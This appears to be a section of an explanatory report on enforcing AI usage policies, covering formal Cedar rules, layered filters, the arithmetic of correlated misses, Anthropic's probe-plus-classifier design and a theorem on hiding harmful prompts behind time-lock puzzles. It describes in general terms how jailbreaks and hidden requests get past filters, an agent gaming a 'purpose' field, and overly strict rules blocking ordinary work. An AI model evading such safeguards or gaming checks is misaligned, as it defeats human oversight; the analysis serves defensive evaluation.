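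*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stronger verifier. It checks policies written in Cedar, a formal language for permissions, by comparing each policy with a reviewed target across every possible request, so it doesn't depend on someone thinking of the right test. In the paper's example, band members and the producer may download an album's tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the finished policy, the verifier produced a case in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

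It could do so only because the target included the embargo. If the exception had been missing from the target too, the policy would have passed. If the target treats "band member" as a job title, members of any band can download the album, and no later check will catch the error. On 200 policies with known correct versions, the system produced an equivalent policy 178 times, compared with 132 for the same model working directly from the text. In the other 22 cases (11%), the system's policy got at least one request wrong or the system produced no policy.

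One way to catch translation errors is to turn each formal rule back into English and compare it with the source. Habib and colleagues' version sent 10.5% of sentences to a person for review and caught 26 of 31 errors. Checks of structure alone did far worse in an earlier test, catching 11 of 120 deliberately broadened permissions.

Translating back may still miss an exception that never became a rule, because there is nothing to translate. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore has a separate goal of coverage, which means that every requirement has a formal counterpart. The shop could number the sentences in its policy and check which part of the code carries out each one. The manager who wrote the policy should do the final comparison, since two models can misread a sentence in the same way.

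### When to use which

Formal rules are the better choice when the relevant facts are already in a database or a tool call. They have no jitter, and rewording the prose policy can't change their verdicts. They also make revisions much easier to test. The school had to run 10,000 requests to look for verdict flips, and could still have missed some. Software can determine whether two versions of a Cedar policy permit exactly the same requests and, if they don't, produce a request that the two versions treat differently.

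But a precise rule can be a poor substitute for the original. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated the medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study into Cedar. Their translation replaced the requirement to use patient data only for patient care with a check that a field called "purpose" contains the words "patient care". An agent can enter those words even if it intends to use the data for something else.

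Their rules were also very strict. On recordings of ordinary tasks, they blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which an agent with Hong and colleagues' guardrails tried to change a record. A recorded agent can't respond to a block by asking for the missing confirmation, so we don't know how many tasks would have failed in practice. But a high block rate on ordinary work isn't evidence of better safety, and Mondl and colleagues didn't measure usefulness.

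Prose works better when harm depends on what a text means. The school could add a field called "dangerous" and write a formal rule that refuses whenever the field is "yes", but a model would still have to make the difficult judgment when filling it in. Prose also lets a filter respond sensibly to cases its author didn't list.

But models also misread prose rules and often misapply exceptions, as Zhang and colleagues found. A person can at least review a formal translation once, before anyone relies on it.

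Most agents will need both. If the chemistry tutor could order supplies, the school might divide its policy like this:

| Part of the policy | What a program can check | What a model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No restricted chemicals | The product number of each order | Whether an answer helps someone buy one elsewhere |
| Course experiments only in class | The timetable and the computer the student is using | Whether the message asks for a course experiment |
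| No instructions for dangerous substances | Nothing useful | The whole rule |
| Advice after an accident | Nothing useful | The whole rule |

The school has to decide what happens when the formal rules and the prose filter disagree. In VEPA, a formal verdict is final, so the model can't block something that a rule wrongly allows. The system can require more evidence for rules that allow than for rules that refuse, although Nguyen and colleagues used the same standard for both. For the tutor, it would be safer if the formal rules could only refuse requests and the prose filter checked everything they didn't refuse. An order for table salt would then pass the product check, but the filter would still check the conversation around it.

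## What does layered enforcement add?

A chemistry tutor that orders supplies would already have two layers of enforcement: a program that checks product numbers and a filter that judges the conversation. Engineers call using several safeguards "defence in depth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear safety, where operators try to run the plant reliably but also monitor it and prepare for emergencies. The argument for AI is similar, since no single safeguard is reliable enough for the most serious risks, but a second may catch what the first misses. How much the second adds depends mostly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

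### The layers and what each can stop

| Layer | Information it uses | What it can stop | A typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation, as the main model reads it | An answer, before the model writes it | A jailbreak that changes the main model's behaviour |
| Input filter | The request and any attached material | A request, before the model answers | A harmless-looking request with a harmful answer |
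| Output filter | The answer so far, and sometimes the request | The rest of the answer | An answer that is harmful only because of who is asking |
| Limits on tools | The proposed action and the software's records | An action, such as an order or a payment | Harmful advice in ordinary text |
| Later review | Many conversations, sometimes across accounts | Further use, through a warning or a ban | Harm that has already happened |
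| Access programme | The user's identity and work | Use of risky abilities by people nobody has vetted | A vetted user who turns malicious or loses control of an account |

For Astra, OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers that run during use, and later detection of abuse. Later detection can catch a harmful project made up of several permitted requests, which a filter that checks one request at a time will miss. Some layers also affect each other. For example, if OpenAI considers an account higher-risk, Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from it.

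Access programmes let a company block more by default, because people with a good reason can apply for an exception. OpenAI's programme for security work is called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop one for biology. It had already released Fable 5 with filters that it partly lifted for vetted users of Mythos 5.

In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. If someone needs ten answers, and each independently has a 20% chance of getting through with no second tries, the chance of getting all ten is about one in ten million. This calculation fails if one jailbreak works for every question or the attacker can keep trying, so the protection depends heavily on preventing universal jailbreaks and banning people who persist.

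### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose the tutor has two filters, each of which misses 10% of prohibited requests, and either one can block a request. A prohibited request gets through only if both filters miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody quantifies their benefit. It uses this multiplication to do so, but only for layers that fail independently.

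If the misses are correlated, we need a longer formula, which *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* applies to jailbreak defences. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between the misses,

share that both filters miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the tutor's filters and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second filter catches only 45% of what the first misses, compared with 90% if their misses were independent.

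Adding a second filter can increase false blocks, because a permitted request has to pass both. If each filter independently blocks 1% of permitted requests, together they block 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. If both block the same 1%, the total stays at 1%.

| Correlation between errors | Prohibited requests that both miss | Permitted requests that at least one blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.50% |
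| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Ideally, a second filter would catch the prohibited requests that the first misses and wrongly block only permitted requests that the first already blocks. In practice, a filter that works differently from the first will probably make different errors of both kinds. For example, adding a blocklist to Uber's allowlist let fewer prohibited requests through but blocked more permitted ones.

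In the earlier example, 100 of a million requests are harmful, and the first filter misses ten of them. An independent second filter catches nine of those ten but also blocks about 9,900 more harmless requests. The extra blocking may be worth it if the nine requests concern weapons, but not if they concern homework answers.

### Why filters miss the same requests

Two filters that apply the same policy text share its gaps. The teacher's four rules don't cover disposing of old darkroom chemicals, so buying a second model to enforce them won't fill that gap. Filters trained on the same generated examples may both do badly in Turkish if none of those examples has a student asking in Turkish. Filters built from the same base model may also make the same chemistry mistakes.

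OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its biology classifiers to make their errors less correlated. This should reduce problems that come from shared examples, but it can't help if both layers follow the same mistaken rule.

Filters can also fail together because some requests are hard for any filter, or because the main model answers some harmful requests more readily than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* attacked seven safeguards separately, using the same 100 harmful requests. Among the six safeguards other than the strongest, the average correlation between which requests got past any two was 0.585. Adjusting for how readily the unprotected model answered each request reduced it to 0.171. Most of the overlap therefore came from the requests and the main model, so choosing a different pair of safeguards wouldn't have removed it.

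### Measuring the overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much the layers' errors overlapped on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take, such as running a command. Of these, 560 should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed patterns, similar to a web firewall's rules. The other four were language models that judged each action.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
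|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed patterns and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two language models missed 29 of the 560 actions together, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also calculates how many independent layers would do as well as a given combination:

equivalent layers = ln(share that all layers miss) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

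The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two models were equivalent to ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3 independent layers, so the second model added about a third of a layer. The patterns and one model were equivalent to about two independent layers.

Using a second model from another company helped little. On the actions that a DeepSeek model also judged, its misses had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.50 with those of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, if sending an action to a human reviewer counts as a miss.

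A model's miss rate can depend heavily on whether the actions it flags for human review count as caught or missed. One model flagged 47 of the 560 actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. A school with nobody available to review messages at night should use the higher figure for those hours.

Yang also found that a layer can improve without helping the whole system. Adding patterns for cloud services cut the pattern layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the pattern layer was combined with any three of the language models, the same actions got through as before, because at least one of the three models already caught every action that the new patterns caught.

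These results favour combining different kinds of check, such as the tutor's product list and its prose filter, but they don't establish that such checks always fail independently. There were few joint misses, and Yang's own tests could not confirm independence. The pattern layer had also been tuned on part of the test material. On 87 actions from an area its patterns weren't designed for, it missed 53%, and a layer with that miss rate adds little even if its errors are independent. On another team's collection, all the layers missed most of the dangerous commands, and the patterns' misses overlapped much more with the models'.

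Nobody in Yang's test adapted their attacks to the filters either, so the measured 1.3% is weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### When layers interfere

Even a correct measure of overlap may not predict how a complete system performs, because one layer can change what the next one receives. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested this by attacking six safeguards together. When each was attacked separately, 47% of requests had got past all six, which predicted the same rate for the combination. In the combined test, 57% got through. The best single safeguard had let through 65%, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as predicted.

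The seventh safeguard, a classifier, let through 3% of attacks on its own. Adding the other six lowered this to 2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The increase in refusals of harmless prompts was much clearer. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the classifier alone led to 26 refusals and the full system to 83. For 23 of those 83 prompts, no safeguard had caused a refusal on its own. Two of the safeguards change how the main model produces its answer, and combining them with the others created new refusals.

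The main model was Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and few companies would deploy this combination, so the 83% is a poor guide to current products. But a developer who had tested only the individual safeguards would have expected 60 refusals, which is a good reason to test the assembled system.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers++, the successor to its 2025 classifiers. Some attacks had got past the earlier system because it judged requests and answers separately. The new system reads them together, which would also let the chemistry tutor's output classifier apply the rule about home experiments.

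In Anthropic's tests, a fairly large classifier that read both sides of an exchange needed about 50% more computing than the separate classifiers. Anthropic reduced this by running a lightweight check on all traffic and using the larger classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

The check that needs less compute is a probe that scores the main model's internal activity, like the one in Fable 5.1's filter. It adds almost no computation because the main model has already done most of it. Anthropic estimates that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

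The system works in three steps:

1. The probe scores the exchange while Claude writes. It averages recent scores so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.
2. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and the answer so far.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the result is high enough.

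In the earlier arithmetic, either filter could block a request, but here a flag from the probe only leads to a second check. If a system blocks only when two independent filters both flag a request, 1% false-block rates combine to 0.01%, but 10% miss rates combine to 19%. The first stage therefore has to be sensitive. It can be, because a false alarm there uses some computing but doesn't interrupt the user.

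Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. Out of every million requests, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the classifier for a second check, and the system would have refused about 500 (0.05%).

Anthropic compared four designs. It counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

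| Design | Added computing, relative to the first | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

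Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the 2025 system's 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured against the 0.073% in the table, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

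Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, which here meant one that answered all eight questions at half the detail. The final system also had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of the four, but the counts are too small to rank the newer designs. If it were as vulnerable as the system with two classifiers, testers would find one vulnerability or none about half the time. The evidence is better that the newer designs as a group improved on the old one. They had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Even this comparison is rough, because the designs protected different Claude models and the reward rules changed.

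Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier design either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The probe and a classifier seem to work well together because their errors overlap less than those of two classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, Anthropic found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This is encouraging because the probe had learned from another Constitutional Classifier's scores and might have copied that classifier's mistakes. Anthropic chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges it used for the comparison, which may make the results look slightly better than they are, although equal weights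 did almost as well.

### A limit on input filters

A filter usually has far less computing power than the model it protects, because it would otherwise be slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that this difference can leave harmful prompts that no efficient input filter can detect.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation, and using many computers at once doesn't speed this up. Ball and colleagues describe a model that can recover a harmful request hidden behind such a puzzle. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the harmful prompt from a harmless one. It must therefore either let the harmful prompt through or block harmless prompts too.

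The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers widely believe this but have not proved it.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internal workings.
- The filter has to accept nearly all ordinary prompts, and there are many different ones.

Amer and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, concerned rules that no algorithm can decide, however long it runs. Here, a filter could solve the puzzle if it had as much time as the model.

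The theorem shows that input filtering fails for at least one model. That model is specially built to look for hidden puzzles and solve them, and the proof doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT behaves this way. Like Amer and colleagues' theorem, this one sets no minimum error rate, so a filter could still stop 99.9% of the harmful requests people actually send.

Ball and colleagues' theorem implies that nobody can guarantee that an input filter using much less computing power than the model will protect every possible model. In practice, attackers have also exploited this difference in computing power. But the theorem doesn't justify the conclusion in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that there will always be a way through any filter-based system. Nor does it justify Ball and colleagues' own conclusion that companies must spend at least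 as much on safety as on capability.

This is a good argument for adding layers of a different kind. An output filter can catch a plainly harmful answer even if the request was hidden, because it reads the answer itself. Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem about output filters, but it applies when the harm is itself hard to recognise, as in their example of a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of customer. That theorem would matter less for the tutor, since most chemistry teachers can recognise instructions for making a dangerous substance. The first theorem also doesn't cover Anthropic's probe, because the probe reads the main model's internal activity and runs after the model has done its own computation. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the probe is secure.

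### Revising one layer

A change to one layer can weaken the whole system, even if that layer gets better. Suppose the school tests its two filters on 1,000 prohibited requests and then retrains the first (these numbers are invented):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first filter | 100 | 80 |
| Missed by the second filter | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by both | 10 | 40 |

The first filter now misses fewer requests, but four times as many as before get past both filters. This could happen if the school used the second filter to label the new training examples, so that the first learned some of the second's mistakes. The new version would pass a release test that checked only the first filter.

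Layers can also depend on each other by design. In Anthropic's 2025 system, one job of the input classifier was to block attempts to get around the output classifier. If Anthropic had relaxed the input classifier to reduce false blocks, more of those attempts would have reached an output classifier that had never had to handle them alone. In the newer system, the probe's score determines which exchanges the larger classifier reads and partly determines the final verdict. An update to Claude could shift that score, as Shire and Kim found for other probes, and so change verdicts even if the larger classifier stayed the same.

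The school should therefore rerun its tests on the complete system, including old jailbreaks as OpenAI did for Astra, whenever it changes a filter, the main model or the order of the checks. Switching off one layer at a time would show what each still contributes. A layer that causes many false blocks and catches nothing the others miss may not be worth keeping. Before removing it, the school should test the system without that layer against attacks designed for that version.

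To measure overlap, the school also needs verdicts from both filters on the same requests. Normal logs often lack these because the software stops checking once the first filter blocks a request. During a test, the software should run both filters on every request and record both verdicts.

The exact model name in the version record matters here too, because the model that answers may not be the one requested. When Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, a different version handled 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the model name in each call's record showed the change.
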